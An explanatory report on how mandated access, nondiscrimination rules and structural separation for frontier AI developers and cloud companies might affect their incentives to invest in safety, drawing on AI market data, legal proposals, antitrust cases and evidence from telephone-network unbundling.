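# How mandated access to frontier AI models and computing power would affect developers' incentives to invest in safety

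## What would mandated access and structural separation mean for AI?

Mandated access legally requires the owner of a facility or service to let other firms, including rivals, use it on terms that a regulator sets or supervises. Structural separation goes further and bars a company from owning two adjacent layers of an industry, such as railway track and the trains that run on it. Governments have long used both on railways, telephones and electricity, where a newcomer often cannot do business without the incumbent's rails or wires. Some scholars and campaigners now want to apply them to the companies that build the most capable AI models and the cloud companies that supply their computing power.

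The case for mandated access and structural separation in AI is mostly about prices, innovation and corporate power. But the same companies also still largely decide how much to spend on making their models safe, and a rule that changes what they may charge, whom they must serve or how many rivals they face will probably change that spending too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law.

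### The layers of the industry

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the AI supply chain into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question uses all four. ChatGPT is an application that passes the question to a model trained by OpenAI. The model runs in a cloud company's data centre, on chips designed by a firm such as Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. "Compute" is the industry's word for the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Below, a "developer" is a company that trains frontier models, and a "downstream firm" builds products on a developer's model.

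How concentrated each layer looks depends on what you count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that Nvidia's chips supply over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put the share at about three-fifths in November 2026. Chips designed by Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. Narechania and Sitaraman collected higher figures in 2023, between 80 and 95 per cent, but those describe a narrower market for graphics processors that excludes Google's and Amazon's in-house chips. Chip designers have even fewer suppliers to choose from. When Narechania and Sitaraman wrote, only TSMC and Samsung could make chips this advanced, and a single Dutch company, ASML, built the machines that print them.

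Amazon took 26 per cent of worldwide cloud computing spending in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Those shares cover all business computing, not just AI. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had roughly a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

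The compute that each frontier model developer uses roughly indicates its size, though it measures inputs rather than sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for December 2025 in units of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100s) | 90% range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others |
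| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rents, mainly from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly the parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Parent company |

The ranges overlap so much that the ranking at the top is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at that date, so a duty to provide access to compute would cover much capacity that frontier developers do not use.

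Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, attribute the small number of leading developers to the cost structure. They argue that a leading model is expensive to train but cheap to run, so the average cost of an answer falls as the number of customers grows. Scarce talent, data and chips also favour firms that are already large. They conclude that the frontier tends towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, while competition among less capable models stays intense. Three years later, their prediction has only partly held. Five developers operate at great scale, and running a model is no longer a trivial expense. Epoch AI found that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users. The price of access to a model therefore has to cover a substantial running cost as well as a share of the training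 cost.

The application layer is crowded and new products appear daily, but many depend on a handful of models whose developers also sell applications. For example, a firm that builds a writing assistant on OpenAI's model competes with ChatGPT.

The same overlap exists in the other layers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains frontier models and sells applications. Amazon designs chips and runs the largest cloud. Anthropic rents compute from Google, whose models compete with its Claude models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Anthropic also planned to buy large numbers of Google's chips in 2026. SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Haranas reported that SpaceX and Anthropic joined the ten largest cloud providers in the third quarter, with 3 and 2 per cent of the market respectively.

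### The remedies

A company that owns one layer of a supply chain and competes in the next has a motive to favour itself. It can charge rivals more, serve them later or turn them away. Regulators have several ways to deal with this.

| Remedy | The rule | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Access obligation | The owner must let others, including rivals, use a facility or service on regulated terms. | A telephone company must let a competitor sell broadband over the wire into your house. |
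| Regulated access price | A regulator sets or caps what the user pays the owner. | The regulator fixes the monthly rent for that wire. |
| Nondiscrimination rule | The owner must offer like customers the same terms, but may choose the price. | A railway charges two farmers the same rate for the same load over the same route. |
| Interoperability | Different makers' products must work together. | Any maker's telephone plugs into the same wall socket. |
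| Functional separation | One owner keeps both layers but runs them under separate management. | A telephone company puts its wires in a division whose managers treat its own sales arm and its rivals alike. |
| Structural separation | One company may not own both layers. | The company that owns the track may not run trains. |
| Horizontal break-up | A court or regulator divides one company into several that compete in the same layer. | A supermarket chain becomes two chains that compete for the same shoppers. |

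An access obligation might require OpenAI to answer queries from the maker of that rival writing assistant, and a regulated access price would limit what OpenAI could charge. Interoperability would let the assistant's maker switch to another developer's model without rebuilding its product. Structural separation of cloud and models would require Google to sell either its cloud business or its frontier models. Functional separation would let Google keep both but require it to manage them separately. A horizontal break-up could split one developer into two, each presumably starting with a copy of the same model and part of the staff.

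These rules depend on one another. A duty to grant access means little if the owner can charge a prohibitive price, which is why Narechania and Sitaraman treat equal pricing as a necessary companion to open access. Separation is also insufficient by itself, since a cloud company with no models of its own could still pick its customers or overcharge them, but it is easy to police. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railroads from carrying the goods of companies in which they held a stake, with an exception for one commodity, and an inspector could establish a violation from the ownership alone. To enforce a nondiscrimination rule, a regulator must monitor the owner's daily conduct or wait for complaints from firms that depend on the company they would be reporting. Functional separation is similarly hard to police, because the common owner still profits when its own division wins.

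The Bell System, the former American telephone monopoly, shows how much a company may favour itself when nothing prevents it. Lawrence's *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* reports that Bell's local companies bought 92 per cent of their equipment from its own factory arm in 1982. Four years later, after the break-up had put the local companies under different ownership, the figure was 58 per cent. Lawrence, who was policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division when he wrote the paper, considers the analogy with AI useful but highly imperfect. Both industries have a central facility that is costly to build but relatively cheap to give others access to. However, a telephone network only carries what its users say, whereas a developer required to serve outsiders would be supplying content that its own model produces.

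### What a developer might have to share

"Access to a model" can mean several things, and they differ in how much control the developer keeps.

The most limited kind of mandated access is the right to send queries. The downstream firm's software sends a request to the developer's interface and receives the model's answer. Because the model stays on computers the developer controls, the developer can log requests, block the ones that look dangerous and cut off a customer who keeps making them.

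Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular task, usually on examples that the customer supplies. The developer can offer this through the same interface without handing over the model. But the adapted model differs slightly from the one the developer tested, and badly chosen or malicious examples can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. A right to fine-tune therefore creates more checking, and more expense, than a right to query.

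The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone with a copy can run the model on other machines, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot reliably monitor how the copy is used or take it back. Lawrence notes that closed models can limit requests for, say, weapon instructions, while anyone can modify published weights to permit them. Some developers still use licences to restrict what competitors may do with published weights.

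Rivals can use a developer's research findings without access to its model. A better training method would help them catch up, but the developer might lose little by sharing a better way to detect that a model is misbehaving, which would help rivals build safer products. Some findings improve both safety and competitiveness. For example, a method that makes models follow instructions more faithfully also makes them more useful to paying customers.

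Compute is a fifth thing that an owner might have to share, and the only one of the five that sharing can use up. Once one firm has used an hour on a chip, no other firm can have that hour, whereas any number of firms can read the same research paper. When chips are scarce, guaranteeing time to one customer makes another wait. The recipient could use the time to run safety tests or to train a more powerful model, and the data centre's owner may not know which.

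### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

Safety investment means spending on alignment, testing, monitoring and security that lowers the chance or severity of harm. Alignment is the work of making a model pursue the aims its developer and users intend. Developers would do some of this spending without encouragement because it pays for itself. Business customers want a model that does as they ask, and good security stops thieves from copying the model's weights.

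The difficulty is harm that falls on other people, which economists call an externality. Suppose, with invented figures, that $100 million of extra testing would cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point. The expected saving is $500 million, so the testing is well worth its cost from the public's point of view. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, through lawsuits and departing customers, its own expected saving is $50 million, and it would expect to lose $50 million by doing the testing.

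Let *p*(*s*) be the chance of disaster when a developer spends *s* on safety, *H* the total harm and *b* the fraction of that harm the developer bears. A developer that cares only about profit keeps spending until one more dollar cuts its expected loss by only one dollar, that is, until −*p*′(*s*)·*b*·*H* = 1. The public would want it to keep spending until −*p*′(*s*)·*H* = 1. If each further dollar buys less safety than the last, a smaller *b* makes the developer stop sooner. Legal liability, insurance requirements and a reputation worth protecting all raise *b*. Bankruptcy lowers *b*, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so *b* shrinks as the disaster grows.

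AI adds a complication when a catastrophe would harm every developer and the public, whichever developer caused it. One developer's precautions then also protect its competitors, who pay nothing for them, and a careless competitor can undo their benefit. Developers may also be in a race, where reaching some capability first brings a larger reward and each month of testing reduces a developer's lead. Vipra and Korinek observe that a concentrated market might be safer in this respect, because firms under less competitive pressure may release models less hastily and take more account of accidents and misuse. They also warn that if much of the economy runs on one model, a single flaw affects all those uses at once.

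A remedy could affect safety spending in five ways, and it isn't obvious whether each would raise or lower it. First, it could change the return on safety work, since a price cap may stop a developer from charging more for a safer model, while customers who can switch easily may reward a developer that offers one. Second, it could change the profits available for safety research that no customer would buy, although a richer developer may prefer to spend them on capability. Third, it could increase the pressure to be first if new rivals close in on the leader, or reduce it if a guaranteed right to use the winner's model makes coming second less damaging. Fourth, a duty to serve could weaken a developer's control over its customers, unless the developer may still turn away dangerous ones. Fifth, a separation could make it less clear who is responsible for safety if it divides the safety work,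 or clearer if two independent companies have to write down which of them does what.

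## Who proposes these remedies for AI, and how far does existing law go?

Narechania and Sitaraman, two American law professors, make the fullest case for these remedies. They want to apply to AI the law of networks, platforms and utilities, which includes the railway and telephone rules. They favor setting rules in advance over suing after an abuse, because antitrust cases take years and deal with one company at a time. They also expect the industry to resist regulation more effectively once it has grown.

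They propose different rules for different layers. They would separate cloud computing from models and applications, so that Amazon, Google and Microsoft would sell computing capacity as a commodity, much like electricity. They are more hesitant about separating chips from the cloud, because the two may work better under one owner. While chips are scarce, they would require designers and manufacturers to treat customers equally. Cloud companies would have to serve any customer at published, uniform prices, and similar duties could cover stores of training data, models and the interfaces that connect software to them. They also suggest a government-run cloud and interoperability between models.

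They discuss safety mainly in terms of resilience. A cyberattack, a storm or one employee's mistake at a cloud company could shut down dozens of AI applications, and customers could not quickly restart them on another company's incompatible systems. Like Vipra and Korinek, they also worry about a single flaw in a widely used model, for example in diagnostic software during a pandemic. More suppliers and easier switching would help in both cases.

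Narechania and Sitaraman also expect competition to improve quality. They imagine a maker of cancer-diagnosis software that spends less on accuracy because it has no serious competitor. Their argument is plausible for faults that customers notice and would pay to avoid. It is less convincing for harm to outsiders, which neither the developer nor its customers bear.

Narechania and Sitaraman would address deliberate misuse by regulating the bottlenecks, though they acknowledge that the cost of compliance could keep new firms out. If the law made cloud companies or developers liable for what their customers do, they would have to screen those customers. But liability would conflict with the duty to serve everyone. A developer that is liable for its customers' misconduct will want to turn more of them away, and a regulator will have to work out whether it rejected a customer because it suspected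 misuse or because it wanted to exclude a competitor.

### Neutrality and the Windsurf case

A narrower proposal, *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), came from Vanderbilt University in January 2026. It would let developers own applications and set their own prices, but would forbid them from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers. The idea comes from net neutrality, the principle that a broadband company should not block or slow some websites to favour others.

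Their main example is Windsurf, which sold a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on request. By April 2025 it had annualised revenue of $100 million, and its default model was an adapted version of Anthropic's Claude. In early May the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose access to some Claude models. A spokesperson said Anthropic was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan told a conference "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan see another possible motive in the fact that Anthropic sells its own coding agent, Claude Code.

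None of these reasons concerns safety. Anthropic used its control over access for commercial ends, and a rule against that would not have forced it to serve anyone it considered dangerous. Windsurf survived the cut-off, although some frustrated users left. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and its competitor Cognition bought the rest. By late 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models from at least six developers, and its default was again based on Claude.

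Ramzanali and Rajan drafted a statute that borrows from the Communications Act of 1934. Under it, a developer could not give its own applications, or those of companies it has invested in, better prices, speed or reliability than it gives similar customers. It also could not give those applications priority when computing capacity runs short, or use a customer's confidential information to build a competing product. It could still sell faster service at a higher price to anyone willing to pay. The rule would therefore leave most of the developer's pricing unrestricted, but would remove the extra profit from steering business towards its own applications.

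The draft does not require developers to serve companies that are controlled by a foreign adversary or on government sanctions lists. It also lets developers act against malicious, fraudulent or illegal activity and respond to security incidents. These exceptions more clearly allow a developer to refuse a known criminal than a lawful laboratory whose questions about viruses worry the developer. The draft has no size threshold. It applies to anyone who offers a foundation model, and it defines that term so loosely that it would cover many small companies with no market power.

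Ramzanali and Rajan list earlier calls for open access, nondiscrimination or similar rules from the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and two writers in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. In May, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), the latter a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, repeated the call in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. They report that nine in ten companies in one 2025 intake at Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, had built their business on AI from the start, and that nearly all of those depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for their models. They also point to a new conflict of interest, since SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, had signalled that it would probably buy Cursor, a coding tool that lets its users choose among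 several developers' models.

Of these proposals, Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) draws most directly on telephone history, using the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened local US telephone markets to competitors. It proposes that an expert agency first guarantee nondiscriminatory access to compute, models and distribution, "subject to national security and safety protections". Safety evaluation, audits and other oversight would follow, on the reasoning that nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test.

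That reasoning confuses a customer's access with an inspector's. A safety inspector can examine a power station without any right to sell its electricity. The European Union's AI Act already makes this distinction. Zapata Sevilla's *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* explains that the Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, track serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack, without giving competitors a right to use them. Governments could therefore regulate safety before mandating access, or do both at once. The Brookings article also concedes that ownership across several layers can improve safety, which is a reason to choose nondiscrimination over separation.

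### The case for leaving developers alone

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) dispute the premise that AI resembles a utility. They agree that training the world's best model is very expensive, but argue that matching it a few months later is cheap. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model for just over $5 million, excluding the cost of the research behind it.

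This catching-up is possible for two reasons. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better methods halve the cost of training a model to a given standard about every eight months. Capability also rises slowly with compute, so a company with far less compute can still come close to the leader. Goldstein and Salib say that, as a result, developers of open-weight models (those with published weights) stay only about six months behind. They add that railways would not have been much of a natural monopoly either if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months.

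They also doubt that a large user base protects a leader. Unlike a social network, which becomes more valuable as more people join, an AI model gains less and less from each additional user's data. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the methods that produced correct answers. This requires well-designed problems more than it requires customers. Prices have also fallen, from the $10 OpenAI charged to process a million tokens (fragments of text) with its o3 model to $1.25 with the more capable GPT-5, released in August 2025.

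Goldstein and Salib's policy argument draws on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. Companies innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working and can earn enough profit to make the work worthwhile. Goldstein and Salib think that about four leading firms with cheap imitators close behind may be near that balance. They believe regulating price and quality would be especially harmful because even experts cannot predict which research will succeed, so many companies have to fund expensive, uncertain projects to find out.

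Ramzanali and Rajan anticipated part of this. They warn of a "serial monopoly", in which each new leader is on top for only a few months but does lasting damage to dependent firms in that time. A small lead may also compound, particularly if models become better than people at improving models. If the imitators keep up, a company that loses access to one model can usually buy or download something nearly as good, but if they fall behind, the case for a duty to share becomes stronger with each release.

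Some of the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out companies that own several layers, such as the supplier Windsurf depended on, which also sold a competing product. They criticize utility regulation in which the government protects a single monopolist and controls its price and quality, which a neutrality rule would not do. They object less to measures that add competitors, which they consider compatible with their argument but unlikely to achieve much.

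They also set aside the largest safety question. In a footnote, they say they are very sympathetic to the worry that advanced AI threatens humanity, and to the idea that slower progress would leave more time to prepare, but they treat this as separate from market power. Their argument so counts faster innovation as a benefit. A reader who believes that capabilities are already advancing faster than safety work could accept their economics and still want less of the rivalry they praise.

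### When competition law compels access

Since none of these proposals is law, a company that wants access to a model today must rely mainly on competition law. It must first show that the model's owner is a monopolist or, in Europe, dominant. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic took 40 per cent of business spending on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. American courts seldom find monopoly power in a company with less than half the market. A European authority could find dominance at 40 per cent, but it would need strong evidence beyond market share.

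Even a monopolist may usually choose its customers. Four cases mark out the exceptions.

| Case | What the owner did | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Aspen Skiing* (US, 1985) | The owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas ended a joint ticket with the fourth, and refused to sell it lift tickets even at full price. | The owner broke the law. It gave up sales and annoyed skiers without a convincing business reason. |
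| *Trinko* (US, 2004) | Verizon allegedly gave poor service to rivals that needed its local telephone network. | Antitrust law did not require better. Verizon had never sold this service voluntarily, and a regulator already supervised it. |
| *Bronner* (EU, 1998) | An Austrian newspaper group refused to carry a small competitor's paper in its home-delivery network. | The owner need share only if access is indispensable, refusal would eliminate the competitor and nothing justifies it. |
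| *Microsoft* (EU, 2007) | Microsoft withheld information that competing server software needed to work well with Windows. | Microsoft broke the law. Its refusal threatened effective competition, even though some competitors remained. |

In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trinko* is the main obstacle. As Narechania and Sitaraman recount, the Court warned that forced sharing may weaken the incentive to invest for the monopolist, its rival or both. It also doubted that judges could set the price and other terms of a deal. In *linkLine* (2009), the Court added that a company with no duty to supply competitors has no duty to charge them a price that lets them compete. A developer could therefore raise the price a coding company pays for its model and sell its own coding agent for less, probably without violating American antitrust law.

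A developer can thus refuse a company it has never served with little legal risk. A customer that the developer once served and then dropped has a stronger case under *Aspen Skiing*. Anthropic ended a voluntary arrangement with Windsurf and turned away a paying customer, which resembles the ski company's conduct. But Anthropic said that it was short of capacity, and if the chips went to another customer, it may have sacrificed no profit. It could also argue that any company would hesitate to supply its chief rival. Both explanations make it harder to prove that Anthropic acted only to exclude a competitor, though neither makes the refusal fair to Windsurf. If ending access is legally riskier than never granting it, a cautious developer also has a reason to keep a new model to itself or offer only short contracts.

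Some lower American courts recognise a separate duty to share an "essential facility", a doctrine the Supreme Court has neither adopted nor rejected. The claimant must show that a monopolist controls the facility and has denied access to it, that a competitor cannot feasibly duplicate it, and that sharing it is feasible. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that clouds, data and models could qualify because most businesses cannot afford to build them. However, several companies have built frontier models, and a customer may have many substitutes, such as the 20 on Windsurf's menu.

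*Bronner* is nearly as demanding. The court ruled against the small newspaper because it could still use the post, shops and kiosks, even though these were less convenient. To win access, the newspaper would have had to show that a second delivery network was uneconomic even for a publisher as large as the existing network's owner. By that standard, no frontier model is indispensable while several developers sell comparable ones and open-weight models follow closely. A model might qualify if it could do some valuable task that no other could. But if imitators need only six months to catch up, as Goldstein and Salib say, the model would stop qualifying well before a court reached a decision.

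*Microsoft* is more favourable to claimants. A coding company whose customers insist on Claude could argue that it cannot compete effectively without the model, even if it might stay in business. The EU's Court of Justice relaxed the rule further in *Slovak Telekom* (2021). It held that the European Commission need not prove indispensability where an owner supplies access on unfair terms, or where another law already requires the owner to share. New access legislation for AI could therefore also make ordinary competition cases easier to win.

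Zapata Sevilla thought in 2024 that the law was already becoming too generous to claimants. He argues that large technology companies are still competing to create the AI business, even if they may dominate their older ones, and that many of their expensive experiments fail. They have less reason to keep trying if a competitor can demand a share of each success. He would encourage voluntary licences and compel access only on objective evidence that the owner's sole purpose was to exclude competition. Such evidence would include giving up profit now to damage a competitor later, as in *Aspen Skiing*. This standard would probably favour Anthropic if applied to Windsurf.

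The Court of Justice moved the other way in February 2025, when it ruled on Google's refusal to let an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. It held that a dominant company that has opened a platform to outsiders may break the law by refusing one of them, even if the outsider could survive without it. Developers built their interfaces for outside customers, so a European coding company would probably rely on this ruling to try to avoid *Bronner*. The court also accepted that an owner may refuse access that would endanger the platform's security or integrity. A developer could therefore defend a refusal more easily if it had documented its security concerns beforehand.

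### What courts and regulators have done so far

The two American cases against Google show how reluctant judges are to split up a company even after finding that it broke the law. Federal judges ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search and advertising technology. Hendrix (2026) reports in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* that neither judge ordered a break-up. In the advertising case, the court put Google under a monitor.

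In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta declined in September 2025 to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. He instead ordered Google to share parts of its search index and some data on how people use its results, but not its advertising data, with "qualified competitors". These can include AI companies that plan to compete in search. Each must meet data-security standards, accept audits and pose no risk to national security. The order is a useful precedent for AI because it combines a duty to share with a screening process that Google does not control. But it covers search data and gives nobody a right to use Google's Gemini models.

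Barry Lynn, director of the anti-monopoly campaign group Open Markets Institute, told Hendrix that the judges had been cowardly. Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust lawyer at Princeton, put more blame on the government. Google had argued that separating its infrastructure was nearly impossible, and the government did not bring enough engineering evidence to show otherwise. A court considering whether to separate Google's cloud from its models would face the same argument in a more complicated setting. It would also need to know which company would employ the security staff afterwards, which was not an issue in the advertising case.

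European regulators have mostly approached AI through older markets in which a company's power is easier to establish. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties in advance on "gatekeepers", large companies that control services such as search engines and app stores. The Act's list of services does not include AI models, and Ramzanali and Wheeler reported in May 2026 that the European Commission had decided not to extend the Act to generative AI. The list does include cloud computing, and in November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon and Microsoft should count as gatekeepers for their cloud services, even though those services do not meet the Act's usual numerical thresholds.

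The European Commission used ordinary competition law against Meta, which had changed WhatsApp's terms to keep out rival general-purpose chatbots while its own assistant remained. The Commission opened a case in December 2025, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to order the company to restore access while the case continued. The rivals have their own models and want to reach WhatsApp's users, so the order would not give anyone access to Meta's models.

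British regulators have made a similar distinction. In July 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority recommended that it consider using its new digital-markets powers against Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. That October it gave Google's search business a special status that lets the regulator impose conduct rules on it. The status covers the AI-written answers in Google's search results but not the separate Gemini assistant.

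## What did access obligations do to investment and reliability in telephone networks?

Much of the evidence on how forced sharing affects investment comes from telephone networks. From the late 1990s, the United States and the European Union made former monopolies rent parts of their networks to competitors, and economists still disagree about whether this harmed the networks.

### What the owners had to share

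The hardest part of a telephone network to duplicate is the local loop, the pair of copper wires that runs from a customer's home to the nearest exchange, where the incumbent telephone company keeps its switching equipment. Under local loop unbundling, a competitor rents the wires, connects them to its own equipment inside the incumbent's exchange, and decides what service to offer and how fast to make it. A cheaper option, bitstream access, lets the competitor sell a broadband connection that the incumbent continues to run.

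The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 covered much more than the loop. It required incumbents to rent out parts of their networks "at any technically feasible point" on just and nondiscriminatory terms. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider whether a competitor would be impaired without a given part, but it read the duty to share broadly. In *Did Mandatory Unbundling Achieve Its Purpose?*, Hausman and Sidak (2005) list 11 kinds of network element that incumbents still had to share in 2003, including switches and the computer systems for ordering, repairs and billing. They conclude that virtually nothing in the network was exempt.

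The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 2887/2000* (2000) was narrower, applying only to the copper loops of operators with significant market power. According to its preamble, these operators had built their copper networks under exclusive rights and paid for them with monopoly profits. The regulation left out new fibre lines to large customers because competitors were already building those. Owners could refuse only requests that were technically unworkable or threatened the network's integrity. They also had to serve competitors as well and as quickly as they served their own retail businesses. The regulation lapsed in 2009, but access duties continued under other EU law, which by then was being extended to fibre.

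Both systems based the rent on cost. The American statute allowed the price to include "a reasonable profit", and the FCC based cost on what an efficient new network would cost to build and run, regardless of what the owner had spent. If an incumbent had paid $1,000 for a line that newer technology could provide for $600, the rent covered $600. European methods varied by country, but they generally let the owner recover its costs plus a reasonable return on its capital. The American formula would be harsh on AI developers. If the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, as the estimate cited by Goldstein and Salib suggests, a model's replacement cost soon falls far below what its developer paid.

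### How a cost-based price can remove the reward for risk

A price that covers the cost of a successful network can still be too low to make building one worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network costs €100 million, including the ordinary return that investors expect. There is an even chance that customers will want it and it will bring in €240 million after running costs. Otherwise it will bring in €20 million.

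Now suppose a regulator lets competitors rent the network at cost. They will rent capacity only if customers want the network, and they will then undercut the owner until it recovers only its €100 million. If customers don't want the network, the owner bears the whole loss.

| € million | Receipts if it succeeds | Receipts if it fails | Expected receipts | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
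| No sharing | 240 | 20 | 130 | +30 |
| Sharing at cost | 100 | 20 | 60 | −40 |

The owner therefore won't build. To break even, it would need a successful network to bring in €180 million, since half of 180 plus half of 20 is 100. More generally, if a network costs *C*, succeeds with probability *q* and brings in *L* when it fails, a success must bring in (*C* − (1 − *q*)*L*)/*q* for the owner to break even. A regulator who looked only at successful networks would see an owner collecting 80 per cent more than its costs, and could easily mistake that for monopoly profit.

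Pindyck (2007) makes this argument about the 1996 Act in *Mandatory Unbundling and Irreversible Investment in Telecom Networks*. Entrants could rent in small amounts and for short periods, while the incumbent could not recover the money it had spent on cables. Pindyck disclosed in a 2004 version that Verizon, one of the incumbents, had commissioned the study. Supporters of the American prices replied that telephone companies had always let ordinary customers cancel and had never charged them extra for that freedom. Pindyck's argument is also weaker for old copper lines, whose owners faced little competition and fairly predictable demand when they built them.

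The problem has remedies short of abolishing access. A regulator can add a premium to the rent to pay the owner for the entrant's flexibility. *Pricing Capital Under Mandatory Unbundling and Facilities Sharing*, a second paper by Pindyck, shows how to adjust the pricing formulas. Competitors can also share the risk from the start. *Estimating the impact of FttH coinvestment (2021)*, which the French incumbent Orange hosts on its website, describes European arrangements in which companies that want to use new fibre must pay upfront or commit to a volume or period of use.

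### What Grajek and Röller found

Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, tested how access rules affected investment by more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 EU countries between 1997 and 2006. They measured investment by the yearly change in each company's tangible fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, adjusted for equipment prices. Their index of regulation averaged five yes-or-no answers for each country and year. Four recorded whether the incumbent had to offer a particular kind of access, and the fifth recorded whether it had to keep separate accounts for its network, which a regulator needs to set cost-based prices.

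Simply comparing investment in strict and lenient countries could mislead, because regulators also respond to investment. If a regulator orders easier access whenever an incumbent builds a large network, regulation and investment will rise together, even if each order discourages the next investment. Grajek and Röller therefore used two influences on a country's access rules that would not directly affect its telephone investment. These were the governing parties' views on markets and European integration, which researchers had coded from election manifestos, and the strictness of the rules in similar EU countries. This let them estimate the effect of regulation that domestic investment had not caused.

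Without this correction, they found no significant effect of regulation on investment. After making it, they estimated that raising the index by half a point, roughly what the 15 older member states did between 1997 and 2002, cut the incumbents' infrastructure by 49 per cent at first and 72 per cent in the long run. The same change raised the entrants' combined infrastructure by 60 per cent at first and 73 per cent in the long run, though the evidence for this was weaker. The method would fail if the political variables affected investment other than through regulation, for example if governments that favoured European integration also subsidised networks.

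Incumbents also invested more where entrants invested more. After allowing for the two groups' reactions to each other, Grajek and Röller estimated that the long-run effect of access obligations was a 47 per cent loss for incumbents and a 96 per cent gain for entrants. Incumbents were much larger, so their loss of €1.1 billion in an average country outweighed the entrants' gain of €444 million. The net loss of investment across the EU was €16.4 billion, or almost 23 per cent of the infrastructure.

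That total is probably much too high. The estimates are changes in logarithms, but Grajek and Röller read them directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. A change of −0.47 in a logarithm is a fall of about 37 per cent, and +0.96 is a rise of about 160 per cent. Applying the exact percentages to the same average networks gives a net loss of roughly €140 million per country, about a fifth of the published figure. After this correction, the estimates still show that incumbents invested less, but they no longer support the claim of a large loss to the industry as a whole.

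Two of their other findings don't depend on the total. Individual entrants appeared to invest less when access became easier, even though entrants as a group invested more. This is probably because easier access attracted more companies, each of which could rent what it would otherwise have had to build. Regulators also granted easier access after incumbents had built more. An incumbent that expects this has a reason to build less, whatever the access price is today. An AI developer could have the same reason to hold back if it expected governments to wait for a successful model and then order its owner to share it.

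Deutsche Telekom, the German incumbent, supported the data collection and gave the project money. It had an obvious interest in the answer, so confirmation from other sources is more important. Grajek and Röller also stress that they studied investment, not consumers' welfare. A country could lose some investment and still gain from lower prices. The value of a company's assets also doesn't measure how well its network works.

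### Did entrants go on to build their own networks?

European regulators relied on a theory called the ladder of investment, in which an entrant starts by reselling the incumbent's service, wins customers and learns what they want, then gradually installs more of its own equipment until it no longer needs the incumbent. Bourreau, Dogan and Manant explain in *A Critical Review of the "Ladder of Investment" Approach* that the regulator is meant to push entrants to build more themselves, either by raising the access price over time or by setting a date when access ends. In 2005 ERG, the group of European telecoms regulators, reported that all 13 national regulators it had examined followed this idea.

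In *Dynamic Entry and Investment in New Infrastructures*, Bacache-Beauvallet, Bourreau and Gaudin (2014) studied 15 EU countries over eight and a half years. They found weak evidence that entrants moved from bitstream access to unbundled loops, and none that they moved from unbundled loops to building their own networks.

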